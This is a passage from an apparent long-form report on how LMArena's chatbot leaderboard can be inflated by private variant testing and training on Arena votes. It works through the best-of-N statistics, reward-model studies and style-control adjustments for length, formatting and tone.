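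Arena has since issued its current policy, which is undated. The policy still sets no limit on variants and includes no plan to publish withdrawn scores. Its sampling rule is now vaguer, allowing adjustments for "leaderboard integrity and overall user experience" but no longer specifying extra battles for new and leading models.

The retirement rule is also looser than the one the auditors criticized. Arena used to say that it might retire a model after 3,000 votes if certain conditions applied, such as the arrival of two newer models in the same series. The auditors found those conditions ambiguous and suggested retiring the lowest-scoring 30% of models in each of three groups (proprietary, open-weight and open-source). Arena removed the thresholds instead. Outsiders can now look up which models Arena has retired, but they have no firm rule to check those decisions against.

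Arena's most relevant reform is the preliminary score. In its reply to the audit, LMArena planned to mark a score as "provisional" only if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, and to remove the mark after 2,000 new votes. Under the 2026 policy, if a developer tests a model anonymously and then releases it, Arena marks the score as preliminary until it has collected "enough fresh votes" after the release, whether the developer tested two variants or 27. But the policy sets no number of votes, and the label does not show how many variants the developer tested.

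Another rule addresses the kind of confusion that Llama 4 caused. A developer can put a model on the leaderboard up to two weeks before its general release, but must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. Under this rule, Meta could not have kept the experimental Maverick's score on the leaderboard while releasing a different version. But the rule would not have stopped Meta from testing 27 variants, releasing the highest-scoring one and truthfully confirming that it was the same model.

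The policy's one numerical limit on private testing applies to the site as a whole. Every battle must include at least one public model, and at least 20% of battles must be between public models only. Private variants could therefore appear in up to 80% of battles and write up to 40% of the answers. Arena does not say how it divides that capacity among developers.

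## How much testing many variants raises a score

A company that tests 27 private variants and releases the winner can gain in two ways. The winner may have had a lucky run of votes, in which case its score is too high. Voters may also like it better than the other variants, in which case the high score is accurate. Published estimates of the total gain range from about 10 to about 100 points, largely because they combine luck and real differences between the variants in very different proportions.

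### Why the highest of several scores is too high

Suppose a developer enters N identical copies of one model. Each copy's score is the model's true score plus a chance error, because each copy meets different voters. Write F(x) for the chance that a single copy scores below x. The highest score is below x only if every copy's score is, and the chance of that is F(x) multiplied by itself N times, or F(x)^N. If one copy has a 90% chance of staying below 1,210, for example, ten copies have only a 35% chance of all staying below it. Singh and colleagues add up this difference over every possible x:

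E[highest of N] − E[one score] = ∫ (F(x) − F(x)^N) dx

E means the average over many repetitions. When N is at least 2, F(x)^N is smaller than F(x) unless F(x) is 0 or 1, so the right-hand side is positive whenever the scores vary.

If the errors follow a bell curve, the excess equals a multiplier times their standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. The multiplier depends only on N:

| Number of variants | 2 | 5 | 10 | 27 | 50 | 100 |
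|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier | 0.56 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 2.00 | 2.25 | 2.51 |

The early attempts raise the score most. Testing 27 variants instead of 1 raises it by two standard deviations, and testing 100 adds only another half a standard deviation.

The number of votes determines the size of the errors. After 3,000 decided battles against evenly matched opponents, a win rate has a standard error (the standard deviation of its chance error) of 0.5/√3,000, or 0.91 percentage points. Near even odds, one percentage point is worth about 7 points of Arena score, so the score's standard error is about 6.3 points. The highest-scoring of 27 identical copies would score about 13 points too high. Halving that error would take four times as many votes for each copy.

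### Separating luck from real preference

The audit's proof compares the highest score with the score of a typical variant. But real variants differ in true skill, as they do in the auditors' own set-up, so part of that gap is a real difference between models. The published score is wrong only by how much it exceeds the winner's true score.

Splitting the gap into real differences and luck requires assuming that the variants' true scores also follow a bell curve. If their standard deviation is τ and the standard error of the voting is s, the observed scores have a standard deviation of √(τ² + s²), and the winner leads the family's average by that amount times the multiplier. On average, a fraction τ²/(τ² + s²) of that lead is real and the rest is luck.

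If 27 variants get 3,000 votes each and their true scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, then τ² is 225 and s² is about 40. Their sum is 265, and its square root is 16.3. Multiplying that by 2.00 puts the winner about 33 points above the average variant. The real share of that lead is 225/265, or 85%, so about 28 points are real and 5 are luck.

The spread of 15 points is invented, because developers do not publish the scores of their rejected variants. Other spreads give quite different results:

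| Spread of the 27 variants' true scores | Winner's lead over the average variant | Real part | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| 5 points | 16 | 6 | 10 |
| 15 points | 33 | 28 | 5 |
| 35 points | 71 | 69 | 2 |

Luck matters less when the variants differ more, because a variant that voters clearly prefer can win without it. A developer that tests near-copies mostly inflates its score, while one that tests very different models mostly learns what voters like.

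New votes collected after the release can remove the 5 points of luck in the example, but they leave the other 28. With a 28-point lead, the released model would beat the average variant in 54% of decided battles. Correcting the bias therefore makes the score accurate, but the company has still released the variant that suited Arena's voters.

Choosing a variant by its Arena score matters if the variants also differ in ways that voters don't notice. Singh and colleagues point out that developers often end up with several candidates that are about equally good overall but excel at different tasks, and that a clear lead on Arena can settle the choice. Suppose the variants also vary in factual accuracy. If accuracy is uncorrelated with voters' preferences, the variant chosen by votes will have average accuracy, whereas choosing by a perfect accuracy test would have given a variant two standard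 deviations better. If the correlation is −0.3, choosing by votes lowers accuracy by about half a standard deviation.

### Why the estimates differ

The largest estimates come from the audit's simulation, in which a family of variants has an average Arena score of 1,200 and the developer tests up to 50 of them. The May 2025 version of the paper gives two incompatible results. The main text puts the gain from 20 variants at about 50 points, while a summary box puts the gain from 10 variants at about 100. Given the multipliers, the first result requires the scores to have a standard deviation of about 27 points, and the second requires about 65.

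LMArena correctly objected that the original plot was not based on Arena's data. The auditors had drawn numbers from bell curves with an "arbitrarily chosen variance", and they could have produced any gain they liked by raising the variance. The May text describes a more realistic procedure, which generates battles and fits scores to them, but it still requires choosing how much the variants differ.

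LMArena could have made a stronger argument, because most of a 50-point gain would come from finding the variant that voters like best, not from bias. If each simulated variant had 3,000 votes, luck would account for only about 3 of the 50 points.

The same is true of a second simulation in the audit, in which a weaker family of models overtakes a stronger one because its developer tests several variants while the rival submits just one. If the difference is real, voters do prefer the top-ranked model, although the auditors present the ranking as distorted. The ranking doesn't show that the rival builds better-liked models on average and might have found an even better one if it had tested as many variants.

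LMArena's estimate is much lower, at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and the gain shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. The method above gives 14 points for 50 identical copies. Ties probably explain the difference, because a tie counts as half a win and so adds less noise than a decided vote. If a third of the votes were ties, the standard error would be 5.2 points and the gain about 12. LMArena's figure is a credible estimate of the gain from luck, but it omits the real gain.

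An independent estimate supports this. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, repeatedly resampled 4,676 real Arena battles to see how much scores varied by chance. With human votes alone, a developer that published the best of 27 variants would gain 45 points. But the sample had a median of only 163 battles per model. For models with 3,464 votes, the median at launch on the live leaderboard, Messing projected a gain of 10 points.

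Messing's best-known figure, 56 points, is the gain when a single language model with one fixed prompt judges the answers instead of human voters. The figure that applies to Arena's human voters is 10 points. More battles would help less with the model judge because its biases do not average out, and with 3,464 battles per model the projected gain is still 41 points. Averaging over three judges and five prompts reduces the gain to 7 points. But Messing's closing discussion describes the 56 points as inflation of Arena scores, and other researchers have repeated this claim.

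### Two copies of the same model

Singh and colleagues also tried the strategy on Arena itself. In March 2025 they entered two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B, a Cohere model that can read images, without telling Arena they were the same. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them.

LMArena replied that the auditors had left out the confidence intervals it had given them, and that the intervals overlapped. The May version of the paper includes them, and they extend about 21 points either way. With intervals that wide, the difference between two identical copies has a standard error of about 15 points, so a 17-point gap could easily arise by chance. LMArena is right that the result is not evidence of a fault in the voting or the scores. But the auditors were asking what a developer could gain by publishing only the higher score. Here it would have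 gained four places without a better model, and wide intervals make such gains easier.

They also entered two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B, both of which had reached the final round of Cohere's internal selection. These scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. Two scores can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap slightly, as these do. The gap is about 2.2 times its standard error, and chance alone would produce one that large only about 3% of the time. Voters probably preferred the higher-scoring version, although the true difference could be from about 4 to about 72 points.

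The auditors describe the two figures as "the extreme ends of the scores obtained". If they picked an unusually wide gap from several readings, the evidence for a real difference is weaker than the calculation suggests. Two pairs of models are also too few to show how much variants usually differ. The auditors did not test more pairs because they did not want to take up more of the voters' time.

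### What fresh votes remove

New votes remove a lucky gain more slowly if the old votes stay in the calculation, because the new ones only dilute it. A winner with 3,000 votes from before its release and 2,000 from after it would keep 60% of the gain, or 3 of the 5 points in the example. Reducing the gain to 1 point would take 12,000 votes after release instead of 2,000.

More than half of a score's boost from luck could therefore remain after 2,000 new votes, when LMArena had planned to drop its warning label. Companies advertise their rank on launch day, when a model has few or no new votes.

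Arena could remove the luck by calculating the public score only from votes cast after the release. The votes a developer used to choose its model would then not count toward that model's score. A new model's interval would be wider for a while, but that seems a minor drawback. Arena could still use the earlier votes to decide which opponents the model should meet.

The 28 real points in the example reflect a model that voters do prefer, but the developer gained them by choosing among 27 variants it had already built, without improving any of them. LMArena's argument that any substantial boost "has to come from substantial model improvements" is therefore only half right. Calling the winner the developer's best model also assumes that the model voters like best is the best one. That may be true for casual conversation, but a few seconds' comparison by a stranger is a poor way to choose between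 two models that differ mainly in how often they give wrong medical advice.

### Correcting for variants that nobody has disclosed

Even if every developer submitted only one model, the leader's score on a large leaderboard would probably be too high, because it is the highest of many published scores. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates this error for tests with a fixed list of tasks. The method draws many smaller, random sets of tasks from a test and ranks the models on each set. It then measures how far the winner's score on each set exceeds that model's score on the full test, and scales the result to the full number of tasks.

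Two of the 173 entries on SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 programming tasks, shared first place with 79.2%. Xu and colleagues estimate the true level of both entries at about 78.3%, a correction of 0.9 points. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than this correction. To check the method, they chose a leader using half of a test's tasks and scored it again on the other half. Across 14 tests, the leader's first score was too high by an average of 2.4 percentage points, and the correction reduced the error to 0.7 points.

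This works because all the competing scores are public. Xu and colleagues warn that selective reporting can add further bias, which their method can't estimate when developers leave scores unpublished.

Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, work around the missing scores by asking how many hidden variants a developer could have tested before its published lead over a rival stopped being convincing. They drew on a 1979 proposal by the psychologist Robert Rosenthal, who dealt with unpublished experiments in a similar way.

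Yang and Chen first divide the lead by its standard error to get a ratio called z. If the developer tested only one model, the lead passes the usual 5% test when z exceeds 1.645. They then assume the worst case for the developer, in which every hidden variant is exactly as good as the rival and the whole lead is luck. They calculate how often the best of k such variants would show a lead that large, and the answer is the largest k for which this happens no more than 5% of the time.

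How much testing many variants raises a score depends on how strongly the variants' chance errors are correlated. On a fixed test, similar models answer the same questions and tend to fail the same ones, so an easy set of questions raises all their scores. Testing more of them therefore adds few new chances of a lucky result. With 27 hidden variants, the threshold for z rises to 2.77 if the correlation between their scores is 0.42, but only to 2.31 if it is 0.86. At a correlation of 0.86, the 27 variants give the developer about as many chances as five independent attempts would.

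Outsiders cannot measure this correlation for hidden models, and it is hard to estimate even for public ones. In one family of models that Yang and Chen trained themselves, the correlation was about 0.90 when they counted every question equally. It fell to 0.46 when they used the leaderboard's own average, because a small mathematics test with 9% of the questions caused 91% of the chance variation in that average. When they also let the mix of subjects vary, the correlation rose to 0.92. They therefore report a curve showing how many variants a lead would survive at each correlation.

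Yang and Chen applied the method to 394 leads between neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks open-weight models by fixed tests. Only three of the leads passed an ordinary significance test with no allowance for hidden variants, so there was little left to correct. The first-place model's lead, with a z of 2.61, would still pass with up to 13 hidden variants at a correlation of 0.42, or 17 at 0.56. Those limits fell to 7 and 8 when Yang and Chen allowed for uncertainty in their other estimates.

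Arena is close to the worst case for this problem because each variant gets its own prompts and voters. Even identical copies therefore have almost independent chance errors, as the Aya Vision experiment illustrates. In 135,632 public battles, Yang and Chen found essentially no correlation between the chance errors of models from the same company. With 27 variants, a lead on Arena then needs a z of about 2.7. For two models with 3,000 votes each, that is about 24 points instead of 15.

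Most of the gaps at the top of that older Arena data were too small to pass even the ordinary test. The gap below first place had a z of 2.47, so it would still pass with 10 hidden variants but not with 27. Another gap, with a z of 3.9, would easily pass with 27. Meta's experimental Llama 4 was in the top ten, but its lead over the next model had a z of only 1.0, too small to be convincing even if Meta had tested no other variants.

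These results hold only if the developer chose its variants before seeing any votes. Yang and Chen's guarantee does not cover a company that reads the votes, adjusts its model and enters a new version, which is a more powerful way of searching. Arena's feedback to developers makes this kind of search easier. Passing the test also shows only that voters prefer at least one of the company's variants to the rival, which might be because it is more accurate or because it is more flattering.

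Yang and Chen suggest that leaderboards ask each developer for the number of variants it tested and a record of how it finalized its set of candidates before seeing any results. The auditors and Willison had already wanted Arena to publish the number of variants. With that number and the record, a leaderboard could publish the curve for each lead.

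## Experiments that train models on Arena data

Besides choosing among finished variants, a developer can train its next model on Arena conversations. To estimate how much this helps, Singh and colleagues trained the same model three times with different amounts of Arena data.

### One model, three mixes

The auditors started with three copies of a 7-billion-parameter base model that Cohere uses for its Command family. They trained each copy with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate example answers. The first copy's training examples included no Arena data, while Arena battles made up 30% of the second's and 70% of the third's. The remaining examples came from a private collection covering instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks. Each run used about 166,000 examples, and the auditors did not tune the settings.

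They then gave each copy the 500 ArenaHard prompts and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to compare the copy's answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size. They also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The audit's best-known figure, a 112% gain, is the relative increase from the first win rate, 23.5%, to the last, 49.9%. The rise was about 26 percentage points, which is a large relative gain because the first copy did badly. A model that already won half its comparisons could gain at most 100%.

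By Arena's formula, raising a model's win rate against the same opponent from 23.5% to 49.9% adds about 204 points to its score, and three quarters of that gain came with the first 30% of Arena data. The auditors call their estimate conservative because some developers have much more private Arena data and could see larger gains by training on it. But a small model that starts out weak has a lot of room to improve, and a company whose chatbot already handles everyday questions well would probably gain much less.

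The experiment also can't separate the effect of Arena's data from the effect of conversational data in general. Every Arena example replaced one from the other collection, and no copy of the model trained on chats from a different source. If the Arena examples included answers by much larger models, imitating those answers might have improved results on any open-ended test.

The auditors point to the flat MMLU scores as a sign that the gains were specific to Arena. This is weak evidence, because MMLU scores barely change during this late stage of training. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained the same model separately on 14 preference datasets, and its MMLU score stayed within about a point whichever they used. Open-ended questions from people who don't use Arena would have been a better check.

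### A language model in place of voters

LMArena objected that the result does not support any claim about Arena itself, because ArenaHard uses "no human labels". The auditors had chosen ArenaHard because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. A much better model will usually win under either human or automated judges, so the correlation is better evidence that the two benchmarks agree on models of very different ability than on copies of one model that differ mainly in whose answers they imitate.

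In *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Bansal and Maini show how much the choice of judge can matter. They trained one copy of a Mistral model on GPT-4o's answers to 10,000 instructions and another on answers by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When GPT-4o compared the two copies on 805 new prompts, it picked the one trained on its own answers by 407 to 396. Claude picked the one trained on its own answers by 489 to 314. Changing the judge from GPT-4o to Claude moved the Claude-trained copy from 7 points behind to 81 points ahead, although the two judges had almost the same Arena score.

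GPT-4o's bias may therefore account for part of the 204-point gain, but a bias as large as the one Bansal and Maini found would still leave more than half of it. The auditors' result is good evidence that training on Arena data moves a model toward answers that score well on ArenaHard, but how much this affects human votes is unknown.

A test with real voters gives better evidence that developers can learn from past votes. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025) describes a language model trained on Arena votes to predict how strong each chatbot will be on a particular prompt. A router uses those predictions to choose which chatbot answers. The router ran on Arena for nine days in January 2025 and took first place, 25 points ahead of the previous leader, an experimental Gemini. That lead corresponds to winning about 54% of decided battles. The router gained it only by predicting which existing chatbot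 voters would like.

### Why last month's prompts help

Arena relies on users asking new questions to prevent overfitting. To check whether they do, Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 single-turn conversations that Cohere received from Arena between November 2024 and April 2025. Removing duplicates and near-duplicates cut the number of prompts by an average of 20%, with a high of 26.5% in March. They counted two prompts as near-duplicates if a program that compares meaning scored their similarity above 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match.

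In one company's traffic, 7.3% of December's prompts recurred exactly in January, or 9% with near-duplicates included. This overlap is modest, but it is more relevant than repetition within a month, which doesn't by itself help a developer prepare for the next month's prompts.

Anyone studying only the public data would miss this repetition, because Arena removes duplicates before releasing the data. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* describes a cleaned copy of one release in which different pairs of models almost never receive the same prompt.

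A prompt with new wording may still cover a familiar subject. Singh and colleagues cite a count of 33,000 published battles in which dozens of questions were about *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer. Arena also caps prompts at 12,000 characters, which excludes many long documents. A developer that knows this mix can give more weight to similar material in its training data, or have a model write new questions of the same kind. The developer would then benefit from Arena's data without training on any Arena conversations, and outsiders would find this very hard to detect.

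Singh and colleagues think it likely that developers are using their Arena data to gain an advantage. Bansal and Maini write that Google fine-tuned its Gemma models on Arena chats to raise their scores, but they offer this as an anecdote and don't measure the effect. Training a Cohere model can show what is possible with the data, but not what OpenAI and Google did with the roughly one fifth of it that each received.

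### From public votes to reward models

Arena's first public release, in July 2023, contained 33,000 conversations with votes. LMSYS's announcement, *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023), cited an estimate that Meta had spent about $8 million on preference data for Llama 2, which Meta did not share. Arena's volunteers had produced a much smaller set that was free to use. Arena later released a set of 100,000 battles, and then one of 140,000, which LMArena (2025) collected between April and July 2025 in more than 100 languages. Researchers still use both larger sets. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), for example, uses them to model users' choices.

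The chip maker NVIDIA has used the largest set to train chatbots. Its report on an open-weight model, *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), describes a reward model that started as one of Alibaba's Qwen models. NVIDIA trained it on the part of the 140,000 battles that the company considered safe to use commercially, a separate collection of annotators' judgments called HelpSteer3, and artificial examples about safety. Given two answers, the reward model reasons about their strengths and weaknesses, scores each for helpfulness from 1 to 5 and then ranks them.

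NVIDIA's chatbot wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and the reward model compared each answer with the next one in a ring. This took 16 comparisons instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair. Responses quickly grew longer as training continued. Most of the growth was in the reasoning that the chatbot writes before its final answer. The reward model was never given this reasoning, so voters' preference for long answers was not the main cause.

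NVIDIA responded by rewarding brevity. Within each group of 16, the response with the shortest reasoning received half a point more than the one with the longest, and the same rule applied to the final answers. The shortest could earn another half point if its quality was in roughly the top fifth of the group. These rewards, substantial on a five-point scale, cut verbosity by 30% without reducing accuracy. Companies that train on the same votes can therefore produce different chatbots if each adds its own corrections.

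*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses the same preference data and rewards for brevity. The earlier *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) did not use Arena's votes. It lists two HelpSteer collections and NVIDIA's own data as the sources of its 82,000 comparisons. The later recipes show that Arena users' votes are used to train finished models, but they do not isolate what the votes changed, because NVIDIA mixed them with other judgments.

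A good reward model can predict many votes, but far from all. *DualEval* (2026) tested two reward models, one proprietary and one public, on 891 pairs of answers to Arena prompts. People had picked a winner in each pair. The proprietary model agreed with the human choice about 75% of the time and the public one about 62%, compared with 50% for guessing. The proprietary model did best on mathematics, at 87.5%, probably because wrong answers are easier to recognize there.

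Votes can also influence reward models that never train on them. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li et al., 2024) introduced a test of how well reward models predict people's choices, which Arena's three founders helped develop. To check the test, the team trained chatbots with different reward models and had users of a crowdsourced platform judge the results. *Open Rubric System* (2026) uses the preference part of this test, which it describes as "LMArena-style", and calls such evaluation a "critical indicator" of alignment with human preferences. Among the open reward models the paper lists, scores on the Chinese questions ranged from 43% to 80%. A developer that picks the highest scorer is selecting for the preferences of Arena-style voters, whatever data that reward model trained on.

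### Arena's voters compared with other judges

The most direct comparison of Arena's votes with other people's choices is now old. In 2024 Ivison and colleagues took Tülu 2, an open-weight model with 13 billion parameters, and trained a fresh copy on each of their 14 collections. They used direct preference optimization, one of the methods that skip the reward model. These are some of the results, on scales where higher is better:

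| Training data | Pairs | Safety | Following instructions | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 91.8 | 44.2 | 56.6 |
| Arena votes, 2023 release | 20,465 | 67.3 | 50.8 | 58.5 |
| Arena votes, 2024 release | 34,269 | 58.1 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's annotators) | 158,530 | 93.1 | 45.4 | 65.6 |
| HelpSteer (human annotators) | 9,270 | 92.5 | 45.2 | 60.3 |
| UltraFeedback (GPT-4's judgments) | 60,908 | 91.9 | 52.8 | 69.3 |

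Training on Arena's votes improved the model's ability to follow instructions more than training on any other human judgments did, but it sharply lowered the model's safety score. That score combines two tests: whether a model writes hateful text when prompted to, and whether it refuses dangerous requests while still answering harmless ones that sound similar. Ivison and colleagues suggest that Arena's volunteers generally prefer more toxic answers.

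The collections also differ in their prompts and answers, so the voters may not account for the whole gap. *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* says that LMArena deliberately kept some unsafe conversations in the 2023 set for research. The training method also mattered, since safety fell only to 79.4 when Ivison and colleagues trained a reward model on the 2023 votes and used it to train the chatbot.

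More recent work traces the damage to particular votes. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) trained a small reward model on Arena votes. It scored 8.9% on a safety test where guessing would score 25%, which means it had learned to prefer unsafe answers. They then found pairs in which one answer refused a request and the other complied and gave unsafe content, and reversed the recorded winner in 1,000 of them. A reward model trained on the edited votes scored 46.2%, with no measurable loss on mathematics or following instructions.

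Two developers could therefore train chatbots on the same votes with opposite effects on refusals, depending on whether they clean the data first. Most commercial developers have strong reasons to clean it, and NVIDIA's recipe included separate safety examples. The safety results show that votes can change a model's behaviour, but they are weak evidence of how Arena has changed commercial chatbots.

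There is much less evidence on how training on Arena data affects length, formatting, flattery and variety, which matter more to whether chatbots are becoming alike. Ivison and colleagues did not report how their training changed any of these. The newer *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) compares five popular datasets, none made of Arena votes.

Studies of the votes suggest how training on them might affect a model. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) measured how closely people's choices matched the wordier answer, on a scale where 0 means no relationship. The figure was 0.16 for Arena and between 0.30 and 0.37 for human annotators in another dataset, MultiPref, so training on Arena votes might lengthen answers less than training on MultiPref would. Movva and colleagues found that Arena voters like an informal tone and people in a third dataset, PRISM, dislike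 it, so models trained on Arena and PRISM would probably differ in tone.

These guesses each concern a single model. To test whether shared votes make competing models more alike, researchers would need to train several companies' base models on Arena's votes, train fresh copies on a different dataset for each company, and compare how similar the models' answers became in each case.

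## What analyses of the votes show that voters reward

An Arena vote does not record the voter's reasons, so researchers infer them from many votes. They measure features of the answers, such as length or tone, and check which ones the winning answers tend to share. But good models may also have a distinctive style. If a chatbot writes long, accurate answers and wins often, researchers can't tell from its wins alone whether voters liked the length or the accuracy.

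### Style control

In August 2024, Arena's researchers tried to explain why the small GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Claude so low. Their answer, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), introduced style control, a statistical adjustment that estimates how models would rank if length and formatting did not affect votes. It covers four features of each answer: its length in tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and its numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. For each feature, the researchers take the difference between the two answers and divide it by their sum:

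(feature of A − feature of B) / (feature of A + feature of B)

An answer of 40 tokens against one of 20 gives 0.33, while 520 against 500 gives only 0.02, although both pairs differ by 20 tokens. The researchers rescale the results so that one unit is one standard deviation. They then add the four numbers, z₁ to z₄, to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄))

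A computer finds the strengths β and style coefficients γ that together make the actual votes most probable. It can separate the two because the style of a model's answers varies from prompt to prompt. If models tend to beat the same opponents more often when their answers are longer, length gets a positive coefficient. A model that usually writes long answers then gets a lower strength estimate than it would if length were ignored.

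| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

A coefficient of 0.249 means that a lead of one standard deviation in length multiplies an answer's odds of winning by e^0.249, or 1.28. In an otherwise even match, the longer answer would win 56% of the time, which is equivalent to a 43-point lead in Arena score. That is more than the gap between first and fifteenth place in November 2026. The same lead in lists is equivalent to about 5 points, and in bold text about 3.

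When LMSYS left answer length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists more than tripled, because long answers usually contain more lists. Each coefficient depends on the other variables in the regression, so the coefficient for lists is not a reliable measure of the effect of adding a list to an answer.

After the adjustment, Grok-2 mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 6th to 4th. The newest ChatGPT-4o stayed first, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied with it on hard prompts.

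Arena later made the adjusted ranking its default, probably before July 2025. Its log of method changes begins that month and has no entry for the switch. In an August 2025 entry, Arena already treated the unadjusted ranking as an exception. It explained that style had different effects on the leaderboard for models that search the web, so that leaderboard would use the ordinary Bradley–Terry model for the time being.

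An adjusted score predicts a model's chance of winning when both answers have the same length and formatting, which may differ from its chance of winning with the answers that the two models usually write. The adjustment also makes it harder to raise a model's rank with longer answers. But style control removes only the average effect of the features it measures, so a developer can still gain from a style that voters like and Arena doesn't measure.

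### Tone and emoji

In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* used a Google model to sort chatbots' answers by tone into five classes, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative answers beat negative ones 65% of the time. LMArena suspects this is because some users ask a chatbot to insult them and are disappointed when it declines.

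These win rates do not account for length or for which model wrote the answer. Once the regression includes both, tone matters much less. The largest tone coefficient, −0.043 for negative answers, is less than a fifth the size of the coefficient for length. The coefficient for emoji is −0.004, close to zero. Even so, adjusting for tone and emoji as well as style lowered the ranks of xAI's Grok-3 and the experimental Llama 4 Maverick and raised that of Claude 3.7.

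Tone is also hard to separate from correctness. One of LMArena's examples of a negative answer responds to a riddle about a girl called Sally, who has three brothers with two sisters each. The chatbot scolds the user for mentioning that Sally is a girl, then concludes that she has seven sisters, when she has one. A voter who rejected that answer could have been objecting to its tone or to the wrong number.

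### How the task changes what voters like

A single coefficient for each feature also hides differences between tasks. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) used Arena votes from 2024 and 2025 to fit an economic demand model in which voters' tastes can vary with the prompt. Complex language helped answers in mathematics and coding but usually hurt answers to requests for practical guidance. Bold text, tables and lists helped most in answers to requests for practical guidance and information.

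Voters also favoured models that scored well on independent tests of knowledge, whatever the kind of prompt. Models that scored well on coding tests got more votes in coding and mathematics but fewer in writing and casual conversation, which may mean that some developers improved their models' code in ways that made their prose worse. Voters liked a positive tone and strongly disliked tentative answers. This dislike is worrying if the tentative answer is the honest one, although tentative answers may also come from models with less knowledge.

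Caoui then estimated why chatbots became more valuable to users between July 2024 and July 2025. Greater capability accounted for 61% of the gain for the average user and 71% for coding. Tone, readability and formatting accounted for 44% to 47% of the gain for practical guidance. These shares depend on how Caoui measured capability, mainly through test scores, but they are strong evidence that Arena's voters notice more than presentation.

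### The French government's arena

The French government runs an arena, Compar:IA, which opened in October 2024 and works in much the same way. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed about 137,000 decisive French-language votes on 116 models. Zilinskas works for Compar:IA. The team measured only the text on the screen when the user voted, and added features of the language to the usual counts of formatting.

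This table shows how much the odds of winning rose with each standard deviation increase in a feature. Both columns control for which models were competing, and the second uses only the 127,092 votes that had every measurement.

| Feature | Formatting only | With length and language added |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of vocabulary | – | +16.8% |
| Bold text | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Length | – | +8.3% |
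| Headings | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Emoji | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Blocks of code | +0.8% | +2.4% |
| Lists | +6.6% | +1.7% |

Bold text and varied vocabulary were the features most consistently associated with winning across the versions of the regression that Zilinskas and colleagues ran. An 11% rise in the odds of winning corresponds to about 18 points of Arena score. They measured vocabulary as the share of different words within each run of 50, so the measure hardly depends on an answer's length. It may partly reflect technical terms, so they avoid calling it richness. The apparent advantage of lists mostly disappeared once the regression included the other features.

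Length was the dominant feature in LMSYS's analysis but not in the French one. The coefficients can't be compared directly because LMSYS used relative differences in length and the French team used absolute ones. The French answers were also already long, with a median of 691 tokens. An extra standard deviation of length raised the odds of winning by 44.6% among the shorter half of answers and by 6.3% among the longer half. Voters may want a full answer but not care about extra length beyond that.

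Bold text raised a chatbot's odds of winning by 15.8% when people voted after one exchange but by only 3.1% when they voted after several, while the effect of vocabulary barely changed. Perhaps people rely less on layout once they have seen more of a chatbot's work. But users chose whether to continue, so those who did may already have been more careful readers or had different questions.

The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. Style control also changes the rankings a lot on Compar:IA's own leaderboard, where it adjusts only for length and formatting. In July 2026, switching it on moved OpenAI's GPT-5.3 from 47th place to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th.

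The adjusted ranking matched one independent measure of capability less closely than the raw ranking did, though those changes may look like corrections to anyone who already expected GPT-5.3 to be the better model. To test whether the adjusted ranking is more accurate, Zilinskas and colleagues compared it with seven independent capability tests, including the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure from the research group Epoch AI. The raw ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with the index, where 1 would mean the same order. Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation to 0.70, and the full adjustment lowered it to 0.64.

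The ranking adjusted for formatting agreed slightly less with each of the seven tests than the raw ranking did. Any of these differences could be due to chance, and each comparison used between 10 and 38 models. The index did not cover GPT-5.3 or that version of Mistral Medium, so it cannot show whether their large moves were improvements. The French data do not support the idea that style control reveals a model's true ability, though it may be useful for other reasons.

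### Whether good layout is a bias or a merit

Voters may favor longer, formatted answers partly because they are more useful. Numbered steps help someone following a recipe, and a list of side effects is easier to check than a dense paragraph. As LMSYS acknowledged, a model that explains its reasoning may write a longer answer and also be more likely to get it right. A regression that removes the advantage of length would then remove some credit the model deserved.

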